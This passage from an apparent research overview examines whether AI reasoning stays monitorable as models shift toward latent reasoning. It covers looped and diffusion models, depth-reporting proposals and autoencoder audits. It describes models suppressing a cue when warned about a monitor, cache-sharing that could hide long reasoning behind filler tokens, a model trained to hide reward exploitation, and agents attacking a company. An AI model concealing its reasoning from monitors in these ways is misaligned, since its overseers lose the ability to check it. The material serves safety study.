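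Each test question contained a cue that should affect the answer. In five of the eight tasks, the cue was the correct answer, presented as the user's guess. A judge model classified whether the reasoning openly relied on the cue. In the stress tests, the prompt also included an instruction not to mention the cue, or a warning that a monitoring system would flag any mention of it.

Some answers would have been right without the cue, and the score allows for this. If $p_1$ is the share of correct answers with the cue, $p_0$ the share without it, and $m$ the share of correct answers with the cue in which the judge found open reliance on it, then

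$$R = \frac{p_1 - p_0}{p_1}, \qquad \text{score} = \min\left(\frac{m}{R},\ 1\right)$$

Suppose a model gets 40% right without the cue and 80% with it. At least half of its correct answers with the cue depend on it, so $R = 0.5$. If the judge finds that 30% of the correct answers acknowledge the cue, the score is $0.3/0.5 = 0.6$. Unlike g-mean², this score doesn't penalise false alarms, so a judge that flagged every response would give a perfect score. Wang and colleagues partly checked their judge by comparing it with two OpenAI models on the logic task, where all three agreed in more than 90% of cases.

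On three tasks, more loops made the reasoning much less informative. These are the scores of the smaller model when the prompt told it to conceal the cue, in percent:

| Task | 4 loops | 8 loops |
|---|---|---|
| Logic | 77.9 | 41.8 |
| Science | 40.8 | 23.6 |
| Engineering | 54.4 | 43.6 |

Scores on the other five tasks stayed fairly stable. Changes in accuracy don't explain the declines, since their rank correlation with changes in monitorability was only $-0.126$ across both models and both stress tests. Text length didn't fully explain the declines either. In some of the examples the researchers read, the model with more loops treated the user's guess as an independent check on its own result, or left it out.

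This is the most direct evidence that extra hidden depth can make text less informative, but it comes from small models running up to twice their usual number of loops. The logic task had only 50 questions, with four attempts at each. The declines also appeared when the model was told to hide something. *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety* (Korbak, 2025) lists models' difficulty suppressing information, even when told to, as a safeguard separate from their need to write down long reasoning. On some tasks, extra loops seem to make suppressing information easier.

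Wang and colleagues also compared looped models with ordinary models of similar size or depth and found no sign that the looped models were systematically harder to monitor. This comparison is less exact because the models differed in training. But the result is consistent with the idea behind opaque serial depth, that an overseer should care about how much computation is hidden, not whether loops or separate layers perform it.

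### The dispute over GPT-6 Astra

In early September 2026, shortly before Astra's release, the technology publication The Information reported that the model uses recurrent depth, or looping. Kahn (2026), in *AI experts worry OpenAI's Astra model may be a dangerous step*, writes that only part of the model uses this method, which saves computing power but leaves some of the reasoning out of the text. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, said that if the report was true, the company seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines.

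Pachocki said in his public reply to this report that Astra's depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. He also wrote that OpenAI cared deeply about monitoring chains of thought and would share more about Astra's architecture in future. He expected monitoring to become harder, but "for reasons not contingent on architecture changes".

OpenAI then acknowledged that its ability to monitor Astra had already "decreased" compared with the previous model, according to a company blog post quoted in Mint's *Caution*, an opinion column critical of the release. Sheffield and colleagues, citing OpenAI's system card for Astra, call the reduction substantial.

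OpenAI has therefore confirmed the decline and given a rough limit on depth. It is less clear whether it has confirmed the looped design. Kahn reports that OpenAI researchers said they had limited looping to keep the reasoning legible, which would confirm the design, but the statements he quotes directly do not mention looping. Sheffield and colleagues, writing after the release, still describe the design as something that "some reporting suggests". Neither source gives the number of loops.

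Several of the experts Kahn spoke to worried less about Astra itself than that other companies would copy the technique and extend it until nobody could follow a model's reasoning. According to Mynet's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zekâ tekniği endişe yarattı*, which relays a TechCrunch article, Redwood Research's Buck Shlegeris warned that OpenAI could increase the recurrence enough to make the model's reasoning impossible to monitor. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz argued that laws might be needed to prevent a race to the bottom. The article also repeats The Information's claim that Anthropic and Google DeepMind had discussed the technique.

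The concern about precedent applies regardless of Astra's present depth, because a developer under pressure from competitors could increase the number of loops later. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Kahn that readable reasoning matters in practice, because after OpenAI's agents attacked the company Hugging Face in July 2026, reading their chains of thought was one of the few ways investigators could reconstruct what had happened.

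### Two explanations for the decline

Sheffield and colleagues say it is unclear why Astra is less monitorable, but they think greater depth could plausibly have contributed a good deal. They point out that a doubling of depth relative to GPT-4 may be a larger increase relative to Astra's immediate predecessors. Open models have become only slightly deeper since GPT-4, and OpenAI's own models may even have become shallower. If the previous model had 0.7 times GPT-4's depth and Astra has twice GPT-4's depth, then depth nearly tripled in one generation. At the historical rate, ordinary models would take several years to deepen that much.

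Pachocki's view that monitoring gets harder for other reasons also has support. Raschka argues that reusing layers doesn't by itself suppress a chain of thought. Like ordinary layers, reused layers add computation before each token, so the model may need fewer intermediate tokens. A larger model without loops would have the same effect. 华尔街见闻's *万字详解GPT-6 Astra，Sebastian Raschka带你读懂循环Transformer与隐藏的思维链*, a Chinese translation of his article with an introduction, gives his example that GPT-5.6 Luna needs 80% more tokens than the stronger GPT-5.6 Sol to reach similar performance, yet nobody calls Sol less interpretable for using fewer. Stronger models write less because they make fewer mistakes and backtrack less.

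If Raschka is right, Sol should also score lower than Luna on monitorability tests, which OpenAI could check. His argument is a better defense of looping than of monitoring, because an overseer with less text to read is no better off if the model writes less due to skill rather than looping.

In November 2025, Korbak, who works at OpenAI, named four threats to monitorability: a shift towards latent reasoning, drift away from readable English, training that puts pressure directly on the chain of thought, and training that affects it indirectly. Only the first is a matter of architecture, and a limit on depth does not address the other three. *The First Few Tokens Matter* tested whether models with more control over what they write are harder to monitor. Across 12 models, the relationship depended on the type of control and the type of test.

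The two explanations are compatible, because extra depth can make a model more capable, and a more capable model may write less. Part of the disagreement may be only about how to describe the same change. To separate the effects, OpenAI could measure monitorability in otherwise identical models of different depths, or in Astra with different numbers of loops, if it uses loops. Outsiders can't, because they have neither the weights nor a way to change the depth.

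### Cached states shared between loops

Pachocki's factor of two is reassuring only if it applies to the whole computation. According to an objection raised in September 2026, a looped model could have a modest depth at each token and still reason without limit across many tokens.

In an ordinary transformer, each layer has its own cache of states for attention to read. Keeping a separate cache for every loop of a looped model takes a lot of memory. A developer can save memory by letting later loops overwrite the states of earlier ones. The paper on Huginn, the looped model mentioned earlier, describes such a scheme.

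Suppose a model runs ten loops per token but can store only five loop states. The sixth loop overwrites the state from the first, the seventh overwrites the second, and so on. On the next token, the first loop reads the slot for loop one, which now holds the state from loop six of the previous token. The model can build on that state for five more loops and store the result in the same slot for the token after that. Each token therefore adds five loops to the longest hidden chain. After 1,000 tokens the chain is about 5,000 loops long, even though the model runs only ten loops per token.

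The model would still have to produce tokens, but they could be meaningless filler while the calculation continued in the cache. This would undermine Korbak and colleagues' central argument, since the cache would carry results back to earlier layers without any readable text. Filler positions in an ordinary transformer, like those in the pause-as-thought models, don't carry results back this way.

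No public account shows that Astra shares its cache in this way. Pachocki's figure rules out a long chain of this kind if it refers to the longest path through an entire response, but not if it counts only the path from one token to the next. Opaque serial depth, as Brown-Cohen and colleagues define it, would include the path through the cache, so depth can capture the problem and the disagreement is about what OpenAI measured.

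### Proposals to report depth

A single sentence from a company's chief scientist leaves such questions open. Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026), published a week after Astra's release, recommends that developers regularly report figures on opaque serial depth that outsiders have checked. The figures would show its approximate distribution across all general-purpose models at least as capable as the best public models of six months earlier. Developers would include internal prototypes, partly because a design is easier to abandon early. They would also publish their method and apply it to open models.

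Outside evaluators might not need to see the secret architecture. Redwood Research suggests that interviews with employees could be enough if employees also had a way to report false statements to the evaluators. That protects trade secrets, but the evaluators would rely on what employees know and are willing to tell them.

In addition to measuring depth, or instead of it, companies could track whether a new method raises ability without written reasoning more than it raises overall ability. The proposal suggests using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Suppose that in the past, every 10 points of overall improvement came with 5 points of improvement without written reasoning. A new design that added 10 points overall but 15 without written reasoning would be shifting an unusual amount of reasoning into hidden states. Before the test, the developer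 should fine-tune the model on similar tasks, because a model that has not been trained to answer immediately would appear weaker than it is.

Companies would also share evidence about monitorability with independent experts, for example every six months or when a new design made a model much deeper. This evidence would include tests that try to prompt or train the model to pursue a harmful side task without revealing it in its reasoning. These tests would address some weaknesses of the depth figure, which doesn't reflect what the model learns. The proposal also asks each company to publish a policy on how it will trade performance against monitorability, and to disclose how much it invests in designs that could allow more latent reasoning.

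Redwood Research also asks companies to say whether their agents exchange hidden states or store them in shared memory, because a depth figure can miss hidden communication between agents.

Others also want monitorability to influence the choice of architecture. Sheffield and colleagues cite *Loss of Oversight*, a May 2026 report from the UK AI Security Institute, on the risk that some architectural changes could significantly reduce monitorability. An issue brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, calls the harm to monitoring a significant drawback of latent reasoning, at least until interpretability tools offer similar insight. The brief suggests that a developer might reject a change that makes a model slightly more capable but its chain of thought much less legible, though it says other considerations could outweigh the loss of legibility.

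## What readable reasoning costs in performance

The better a less legible design performs, the more reason developers have to choose it. In theory, latent reasoning can solve some problems in far fewer steps than written reasoning. In experiments, it has usually used fewer tokens but been less accurate, although several designs from 2026 have narrowed the accuracy gap.

### The theoretical case for latent steps

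A latent thought has thousands of times the capacity of a written token, and Zhu and colleagues argue in their survey that latent reasoning could follow paths that have no equivalent in words. But neither point shows that a model would make good use of these advantages. More precise arguments are based on the number of steps a problem needs.

In *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought*, Xu and Sato (2025) describe a problem as a graph of operations, each of which uses the results of earlier ones. The graph's size is the number of operations, and its depth is the length of the longest chain of dependent operations. A model that writes its steps can work through the graph one operation at a time, so the number of steps grows with the size. A latent model can hold several results in one state and do all the operations at the same level together, so the number of steps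 grows with the depth.

The team problem has three operations, and each one after the first needs the previous result, so latent reasoning saves no steps. In the crossword problem, $10 \times 3$ and $5 \times 8$ don't depend on each other, so two latent steps can replace three written ones. The saving is large when a problem has many independent operations. For example, adding 1,024 numbers in pairs takes 1,023 additions but has a depth of 10.

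For an input of length $n$, Xu and Sato compare what the two kinds of model can solve in about $\log^k n$ steps:

$$\text{Latent}[\log^k n] = \mathsf{TC}^k, \qquad \text{Written}[\log^k n] \subseteq \mathsf{TC}^{k-1}$$

$\mathsf{TC}^k$ is the set of problems that circuits of depth about $\log^k n$ can solve with a polynomial number of gates, some of which may take a majority vote over many inputs. One pass of a transformer corresponds to a circuit of constant depth, so each latent step adds a constant amount of depth. Written steps add less, because there are only polynomially many possible texts of $\log n$ tokens, and a constant-depth circuit can replace $\log n$ written steps at once by checking all these texts in parallel. If $\mathsf{TC}^{k+1}$ is larger than $\mathsf{TC}^k$ for every $k$, as complexity theorists generally assume, a model with latent steps can solve problems that a model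 with written steps can't solve in the same number of steps.

The result allows a different model for each input length, and the latent model may grow with the number of operations in the graph. It also counts steps rather than total arithmetic, and a looped transformer reprocesses the whole text in every loop. Xu and Sato defend this by arguing that modern chips do such parallel work efficiently. A model that writes out its reasoning can still solve all these problems if it may write for longer, so the theorem is more about speed than about what is possible.

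Xu and Sato also prove an advantage for written reasoning. A model that draws its tokens at random can estimate how many solutions a problem has, such as the number of ways to colour a map, even when a latent model without random choices can't feasibly compute the exact count.

Zhu, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning by Superposition*, give the best-known result about graphs. The model receives a list of one-way connections between $n$ points, a starting point and two possible destinations, and must identify which destination can be reached from the start. They prove that a two-layer transformer can do this with $D$ latent thoughts, where $D$ is the greatest number of connections on the shortest route between any two points. Each thought is a mixture of the points reached so far, as in the search described earlier, and the next thought adds the points one connection further on. The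 best known method using written steps needs on the order of $n^2$ steps, so a graph with 100 points and $D = 5$ would take 5 latent thoughts or roughly 10,000 written steps.

But nobody had proved that written reasoning needs that many steps, and the researchers say a shorter method may exist. Their proof also assumes that the vectors for all tokens are at right angles to each other, which requires at least one dimension per token. The construction sets aside three blocks of that size, so the hidden state must have more than three times as many numbers as the vocabulary has tokens. GPT-2's hidden state has 768 numbers, while its vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens. A real model would have to use overlapping directions, which would blur a mixture of many points. In the researchers' experiments, a two-layer latent model did beat a 12-layer model with written steps on this task, but it was trained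 from scratch, whereas the models in the comparisons below were fine-tuned.

### Accuracy and token counts in small models

Dilgren and Wiegreffe trained separate models to answer directly, to write their steps, and to reason with Coconut or CODI. The table gives accuracy in percent and the average number of tokens per answer, which includes the six latent thoughts:

| Model and method | GSM8k accuracy | GSM8k tokens | ProsQA accuracy | ProsQA tokens |
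|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, direct answer | 16.8 | 3.2 | 76.0 | 9.5 |
| GPT-2, written steps | 41.6 | 31.0 | 74.2 | 51.6 |
| GPT-2, Coconut | 33.1 | 9.2 | 98.0 | 15.5 |
| GPT-2, CODI | 42.2 | 12.3 | 81.6 | 18.2 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, direct answer | 30.1 | 4.2 | 87.8 | 8.6 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, written steps | 59.4 | 29.7 | 95.2 | 42.6 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, Coconut | 35.7 | 10.2 | 97.6 | 14.7 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, CODI | 56.0 | 13.2 | 99.0 | 17.7 |

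In arithmetic on Llama, CODI loses $59.4 - 56.0 = 3.4$ points of accuracy and saves $29.7 - 13.2 = 16.5$ tokens, or about 0.2 points per token saved. Coconut loses 23.7 points and saves 19.5 tokens, or about 1.2 points per token. Answering directly loses slightly less, 1.15 points per token, so on this measure Coconut is no better than skipping the reasoning.

On ProsQA, the latent models seem to win on both counts. *OneLatent*, which compresses a whole chain of thought into a single latent token, shows a similar pattern: *OneLatent* (2026) reports that logic tasks gain more from its method than tasks heavy in arithmetic. But the latent models of Dilgren and Wiegreffe had learned from worked solutions, while the models that answer directly had not. They therefore repeated the control of Cywinski and colleagues, in which one model answers in all three ways. These are the GSM8k results:

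| Model | Direct answer | Latent thoughts | Written steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, Coconut | 22.4 | 22.1 | 41.3 |
| GPT-2, CODI | 27.8 | 33.7 | 37.2 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, Coconut | 29.2 | 30.1 | 59.4 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, CODI | 36.1 | 33.7 | 53.6 |

Latent thoughts clearly helped only in CODI on GPT-2, and written steps beat them by 3.5 to 29.3 points in every comparison outside ProsQA. On ProsQA, latent reasoning scored within 0.4 points of direct answering, and written steps scored lower than both, so a developer could save the tokens on these puzzles by having the model answer directly.

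In the control, where CODI on Llama learned three modes at once, it scored 22.3 points lower in latent mode than the separately trained model, but only 5.8 points lower in written mode. Latent mode may need more dedicated training. Cywinski and colleagues had found latent thoughts almost as accurate as written steps in the same kind of model, so the size of the gap between the two modes is uncertain.

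Other results have been reproduced more closely. Dilgren and Wiegreffe's Coconut models on GPT-2 came within about one percentage point of the published accuracies on all three datasets, and their CODI results on Llama were within half a point. The exception was Coconut on Llama, which scored 35.7% in arithmetic, compared with the published 45.3%. Wei and colleagues had also fallen far short of the published figure.

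### Full-bandwidth transformers

The full-bandwidth transformer writes ordinary text and has a latent channel beside it. Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Full-bandwidth Transformer*, combine the token just written, with vector $e_t$, and the top-layer state $h_{t-1}$ that produced it. The next input is

$$W^H h_{t-1} \odot \sigma(W^G e_t)$$

where $W^H$ and $W^G$ are learned matrices, $\sigma$ squeezes each number into the range from 0 to 1, and $\odot$ multiplies the two vectors number by number. The token therefore controls how much of each number in the transformed state gets through. This adds less than 1% to the cost of producing a token.

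Training is harder because each position needs the finished state of the one before, whereas an ordinary transformer learns from all positions in a text at once. The researchers approximate these states by running the whole text through the model two or three times, each time passing the states from the previous run one position to the right. To limit the extra computation, they train the model in the ordinary way for the first 75% of the training tokens.

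When the researchers used only one or two runs per batch, the model became unstable once the feedback continued for longer than in training. Using three runs in just 3% of batches kept the model stable even after 1,000 rounds of feedback. The researchers don't know why three runs are enough, and training sometimes failed when they cut back further.

They trained models with a billion weights. After instruction tuning, the accuracies in percent were:

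| Test | Ordinary, 400 billion tokens | Ordinary, 1 trillion tokens | Full-bandwidth, feedback off | Full-bandwidth, feedback on | Feedback on, prompt read twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 68.4 | 70.1 | 68.1 | 70.7 | 73.1 |
| MATH-500 | 46.4 | 47.4 | 45.4 | 49.0 | 48.8 |
| HumanEval (code) | 44.9 | 50.0 | 45.7 | 46.4 | 48.8 |
| MBPP (code) | 40.3 | 41.9 | 40.2 | 41.4 | 42.3 |

The full-bandwidth model in the table was pre-trained on 400 billion tokens, but the repeated runs meant this took as much compute as ordinary pre-training on 600 billion. When it read the prompt twice, it beat the ordinary model trained on a trillion tokens on three of the four tests. Some of this advantage may come from instruction tuning, which used three runs per batch for the full-bandwidth model and one for the ordinary models. Switching the feedback on in the same model raised accuracy by 0.7 to 3.6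 points, which is the cleanest measure of what the channel adds when the model answers.

Before instruction tuning, the feedback also often shortened the model's written reasoning. The effect was weaker after tuning or when the prompt contained worked examples. Wang and colleagues suspect that examples written by ordinary models lead the model to spell everything out again, and suggest that training it on its own answers might preserve the shorter style.

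They also point out, correctly, that feedback doesn't change how fast the total depth of a calculation grows with the length of the text. But with feedback the chain can pass through hidden states, whereas in an ordinary model it has to pass through written tokens. Opaque serial depth therefore grows with every token, as it does in Coconut, even though the output looks like an ordinary chain of thought.

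### Abstract chain of thought

Abstract chain of thought replaces written reasoning with abstract tokens. In *Thinking Without Words*, Ramji, Naseem and Fernandez Astudillo (2026) added 64 of these tokens to the vocabularies of three models with 3 to 8 billion weights, and let the models write up to 128 tokens from this set before answering. The tokens mean nothing at first, so training starts from written solutions. The model can use the solution when processing the abstract tokens, but only the question and those tokens when producing the answer, which pushes it to store useful information in the tokens. It then learns to produce them from the question alone. After three rounds of this, reinforcement learning rewards the sequences that lead to good answers.

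On MATH-500, Qwen3-8B scored 90.8% with 144 tokens per answer when it reasoned in abstract tokens, compared with 92.6% and 1,671 tokens after similar training with written reasoning. Abstract tokens did slightly better than written reasoning at following instructions and at questions that combine several documents. Reinforcement learning without the preparation failed to improve on the original model, scoring 82.0% against 82.4%. An older method that gradually removes written steps without replacing them reached 88.6% with 169 tokens, so most of the token savings don't depend on the abstract tokens.

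On the harder problems of the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition for strong school students, the abstract model scored 24.4% and the written one 25.6%. The closeness of these scores is less impressive given that the abstract model still produced 3,438 tokens per problem. At most 128 of these could be abstract, so more than 3,300 were ordinary text, presumably including a good deal of working.

The written baseline was also weak, because Ramji and colleagues ran the Qwen models with their built-in thinking mode off. *LaTER* (2026) reports 70.0% on the same competition for the larger Qwen3-14B with ordinary written reasoning, using 15,730 tokens. The difference in model size is unlikely to explain most of the gap between this score and the baseline. So abstract reasoning nearly matches a short written chain, but these figures don't show that it can replace a long one.

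*LaTER* has the model explore in latent thoughts for a limited stretch, then write out its checks and answer. Without new training, this raised the score to 73.3% and cut token use by a third, to 10,661. The competition has 30 problems, so the gain is about one problem, but the reduction in tokens is substantial. Fine-tuning on 69,000 examples raised the score to 80.0%, although some of that gain may come from the examples themselves.

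### Recurrent-depth models

In 2025, Geiping and colleagues trained Huginn, a recurrent-depth model (a looped transformer) with 3.5 billion weights, on 800 billion tokens. They reported that extra loops improved its reasoning, up to a computing load comparable to that of a model with 50 billion weights. Later that year, Lu and colleagues tested the released model on arithmetic and found that extra loops brought only marginal gains. Huginn still performed much worse than models that write out their steps.

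ByteDance's Ouro models, which have up to 2.6 billion weights and were trained on 7.7 trillion tokens, are stronger. Their developers report that they match ordinary models with up to 12 billion weights. The smaller size saves more memory than computation, because each loop through the same layers takes as much computation as running a new set. The models can also write a chain of thought, so their loops supplement readable reasoning rather than replace it.

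The main gains reported for Ouro, the full-bandwidth transformer and abstract chain of thought all come from the teams that built them. Several groups have published designs similar to the full-bandwidth transformer, which makes its gains more plausible but does not replicate the experiment.

### Two forecasts

One forecast is that competition will push developers towards latent reasoning. Long chains of thought are expensive, and a company that gets the same answers with a third fewer tokens can charge less or serve more customers. The full-bandwidth transformer makes the change look easy, because a developer can add the feedback late in the training of an ordinary model. The gains needn't be large, since companies spend heavily on improvements of a few percent. If the reports of looping in GPT-6 Astra are right, one leading company has already moved partway to latent reasoning.

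The opposing forecast is that pre-training on human text makes written reasoning hard to displace. People have written down an enormous number of arguments, calculations and proofs, and a model learns to reason in words by imitating them, without a designed curriculum. No comparable collection of latent thoughts exists. Coconut, CODI and abstract chain of thought all learn from written solutions first, and abstract tokens failed when the model had to learn to use them from scratch through reinforcement learning.

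Reinforcement learning is also easier with text. It often requires computing how probable a stored answer is under the current version of a model. An ordinary transformer can do this for every token in parallel. With latent feedback, the model has to rebuild its hidden states one token at a time, because each depends on the one before. Wang and colleagues found that three parallel runs give a close approximation, but they haven't tried using it for reinforcement learning.

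The evidence favours the second forecast for designs that replace text, since none has matched long written reasoning on hard problems. The evidence against designs that keep the text and add a hidden channel is much weaker. Those designs benefit from pre-training on human writing as much as any other model does, so models could keep writing out their reasoning while doing less and less of the work in text.

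A developer could test the forecasts by training two frontier models, one with latent feedback and one without, on the same data with the same total computing power, and putting both through full reinforcement learning. Both would then attempt problems too hard for a single pass, using equal computing power per answer. The model without feedback could write as much text as that limit allowed. Wang and colleagues estimated that, at a billion weights, feedback helped roughly as much as training on 1.5 times as many tokens. A lead of that size at the frontier would be worth a great deal of money, and competitors would probably copy the design. If the lead vanished after reinforcement learning, developers would have little reason to give up readable text.

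The developer should also switch the feedback off in the finished model and measure how far accuracy falls. If accuracy falls by only a point or two, as it did in most of the small-scale tests, the written text probably still contains most of the reasoning. A large fall would mean the model has come to depend on the hidden channel, even if its chain of thought is as readable as before.

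## Combining the three approaches

Switching off a hidden channel shows how much a model depends on it, but not what the channel carries. A developer can instead restrict the channel so that only a few readable items get through. If the model performs as well as before, those items were enough for its task, and an auditor can concentrate on them. The restriction helps with the biggest problem in decoding, which is that an auditor can't tell what her tools have missed. She still needs decoding to learn what the items that get through mean.

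A combination of methods can also have the faults of each. For example, a developer who builds a bottleneck from the features of a sparse autoencoder might end up with slots that leak information and would have been different with another random seed.

### Narrowing the channel in DiffusionGemma

The most thorough combination so far concerns DiffusionGemma, Google DeepMind's text diffusion model. It starts with a canvas of 256 random tokens and revises them in up to 48 denoising steps, though 12 to 16 are usually enough. Within a step, every position can attend to every other, including later ones. Each step produces a probability $p_i(v)$ for each token $v$ at each position $i$. The model samples a token at each position from these probabilities and keeps it where uncertainty is fairly low. It fills the other positions with random tokens and revises them in the next step.

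The canvas is readable, but the model also passes on one vector per position:

$$s_i = \sum_v p_i(v)\, e_v$$

Here $e_v$ is the model's input vector for token $v$. If the model gives "8" a probability of 0.70 and "9" a probability of 0.20, $s_i$ is mostly the vector for "8" with some of the vector for "9" mixed in. These mixtures let the model carry several possibilities into the next step, but they don't appear in the canvas.

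This channel is the reason for the two estimates of opaque serial depth given earlier, 28.6 and 1.1 times that of the matching Gemma 4 model. Gemma's longest hidden chain has up to 21,235 operations. DiffusionGemma's has up to 608,016 over 48 steps if the vectors are unreadable, and up to 23,571 if each step ends in something readable. (At the usual number of steps, the larger figure would be about a third as big.)

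*How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* tested which estimate is fairer by discarding most of the mixture. At each position, only tokens with a probability of at least 0.03 kept their values, and the rest of the probability was spread evenly over the remaining vocabulary. In the example above, "8" and "9" keep their 0.70 and 0.20, and all the other tokens share 0.10 equally. The model did as well as before on tests of programming, competition mathematics and graduate-level science. Keeping the eight most probable tokens instead worked equally well.

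DiffusionGemma's vectors are easier to restrict to readable tokens than Coconut's because they are built from token vectors, which already makes them partly readable. The threshold then restricts them further, but "a few tokens" slightly understates what remains. Up to 33 tokens can pass a threshold of 0.03, and each keeps its exact probability. A model could in principle use the difference between 0.70 and 0.71 as a signal, which is the same leakage that let a bottleneck tell cats from dogs. Rounding the probabilities would prevent this, but the researchers didn't try it.

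The researchers checked whether the surviving tokens made sense by running the model on 800 prompts from real users and comparing each surviving token with the finished text. A token counted as interpretable if it matched, or was close in meaning to, the final token at its position or one up to ten positions away. With the threshold of 0.03, more than 85% of the tokens qualified even in the first steps. When the filter instead kept the eight most probable tokens, many didn't qualify, especially late in the process, when the model gives one token nearly all the probability and the other seven are close to noise. Neither filter reduced performance, but the threshold leaves an auditor with much less to explain.

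The 85% figure calls for caution because a comma will usually have a match within ten positions, whatever the model is doing. A match also shows only that a token is a guess at the output, not that the output accurately describes the reasoning.

The researchers also used the tests of Guan and colleagues to compare how well a second model could infer facts about each model's behaviour from its full response. DiffusionGemma and Gemma 4 scored about the same. Only six of the twelve public datasets allowed a comparison, because in five at least one model hardly reacted to the planted influence, and in another DiffusionGemma never misbehaved. DiffusionGemma wrote shorter reasoning in every test, which would normally make monitoring harder, so a similar score is a fairly good sign. But the responses ran over many canvases, which DiffusionGemma writes one after another, much as an ordinary model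 writes tokens. Reasoning that fits inside a single canvas may be harder to monitor, and nobody has tested that.

### Values that disappear from the final text

One example shows why an auditor may need the intermediate canvases. The researchers asked DiffusionGemma to continue a sequence in which each term is the sum of the two before it, and to write "Gold" in place of any 3 in the units position. A 13 should therefore appear as "1Gold", although the model needs the value 13 to work out the next term. In successful runs, it often wrote the 3 first, filled in the later terms, and replaced the 3 with "Gold" once those terms had settled. The 3 never appears in the finished answer. (Gemini 2.5 Pro, an ordinary language model, can't do this task without a chain of thought.)

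The finished text can also mislead readers about the order in which the model wrote it. DiffusionGemma was asked how many square numbers lie between 400 and 800, with the answer first and the reasons afterwards. It initially favoured 9, which would be right if 400 itself counted. Over the next three steps it filled in the reasoning below, worked out the square roots of the endpoints, and changed the answer above to 8. Someone who saw only the final text might suspect that the model had guessed 8 and then justified it, but the saved canvases show that the reasoning came before the 8. They could also reveal the opposite case, in which the model settles on an answer in the first step and then writes a long justification for it.

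Saving the canvases means that a monitor reading every draft has to process many times as much text. The drafts can also be hard to follow. At one point in the squares problem, the model held two versions of the sentence at once, one with a two-digit answer and one with a single-digit answer, with all later words shifted by one position.

The researchers warn that these reassuring results may depend on how Google trained this model, and that extensive reinforcement learning on final answers could make the vectors more opaque. Sheffield and colleagues propose a stricter rule for readable steps, which excludes any sum of several token vectors. They argue that no such input occurs in ordinary text, so pre-training gives it no meaning. This rule seems to exclude DiffusionGemma's mixtures even after the threshold. The disagreement arises partly because a company deciding whether to train a model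 needs a rule it can apply in advance, while an auditor with a finished model can test whether its mixtures are readable.

### Turning a hidden state into text and back

A natural language autoencoder applies a text bottleneck to the hidden states of an ordinary model. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built one from two copies of the model under study. The verbalizer receives a hidden state $h$ in place of one token of its prompt and writes a description $z$ of up to about 500 tokens. The reconstructor reads only $z$ and tries to rebuild the state. Training minimises

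$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\big[\|h - \text{AR}(z)\|^2\big], \qquad z \sim \text{AV}(\cdot \mid h)$$

where AV is the verbalizer and AR the reconstructor. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for a more accurate reconstruction. In this combination, the developer builds in a readable step and restricts its length, and the training recovers the content without any labels. The audited model itself stays unchanged.

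The loss does not require $z$ to be readable, and in some early runs $z$ became garbled text even as the reconstructions improved. To prevent this, the team first trained both copies on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5, and penalised the verbalizer for drifting from the style of those summaries.

They report the fraction of variance explained,

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}\,\|h - \bar h\|^2}$$

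where $\bar h$ is the average state. If guessing the average gives an error of 0.50 and the reconstruction gives 0.15, the FVE is $1 - 0.15/0.50 = 0.70$. For three Claude models, it rose from between 0.3 and 0.4 after the summaries to between 0.6 and 0.8. So the text loses 20% to 40% of the variation in the states, and the size of the loss is a poor guide to its importance. In the experiments with the Jacobian lens, 10% to 15% of a probe's variance carried most of the causal effect.

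The descriptions were useful in practice. When an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 answered some English prompts in Russian, the descriptions mentioned Russian long before the answer began, which led researchers to faulty training examples that paired translated prompts with untranslated replies. In another test, automated agents investigated a model trained to exploit errors in reward models and hide this aim, much like the one in the blind audit of 2025. Agents without access to the training data sometimes found the root cause just by chatting with the model and reading the descriptions. Sparse autoencoders didn't reliably help. However, the verbalizer was itself a copy of the altered model, so some of what it wrote may have come from its own memory of the training documents rather than the state it was describing. The results also depended on the layer, as autoencoders trained two-thirds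 of the way up the network never mentioned reward models, although they did name particular biases.

The researchers also tested whether the states they had described affected behaviour. They gave Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet ending in "grab it", and the description at the line break suggested a plan to rhyme it with "rabbit". They changed the rabbit to a mouse in the description, rebuilt a state from each version, and added the difference between the two to the model's real state. About half the time, the model then ended its line in "mouse" or "house". Replacing the real state with the one rebuilt from the edited description had no effect on Opus 4.6. The same replacement consistently produced "mouse" in Claude Haiku 3.5, where the autoencoder was trained at the layer in which earlier researchers had located the rhyme plan. The replacement may therefore have failed on Opus because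 the researchers read the wrong layer, though they also suggest that the plan may be spread over several tokens or the reconstruction may be imperfect.

### True descriptions and useful ones

The descriptions also contain false claims, including names and quotations that appear nowhere in the model's input. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed about the same throughout training. Claims were more reliable when they concerned the general theme rather than details, or when they recurred at several neighbouring tokens. Deleting a true claim usually damaged the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to show whether a single claim was true.

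The descriptions could also carry a hidden code between the two copies, since 500 tokens at 15 bits each can hold up to 7,500 bits. But paraphrasing a description, shuffling its points or translating it into French reduced the FVE only slightly, so most of the information seems to lie in the ordinary meaning of the words.

Even a truthful description might not explain anything. Šekrst and Geld (2026) point out in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that an accurate reconstruction proves only that the text identifies the state. In the team problem, a description such as "a team of 3 recruits 5 more people" could let the reconstructor, which can add, rebuild a state that contains the 8. An auditor would learn which problem the model was reading but not that it had reached 8. A wrong description could allow an equally accurate reconstruction if the verbalizer always made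 the same mistake and the reconstructor had learned to correct for it.

Šekrst and Geld accept that if editing a description changes the model's behaviour, the two are causally connected, but they doubt that this shows what kind of state the model was in. In one experiment, researchers changed "rewarded" to "penalised" in a description, and Opus 4.6 became more likely to obey the user instead of a reward formula in its instructions. The researchers concluded that the description had captured a belief about the reward, but the edit may simply have acted like a new instruction. This objection seems right, though an auditor who wants to predict behaviour may not need to know whether the state is a belief.

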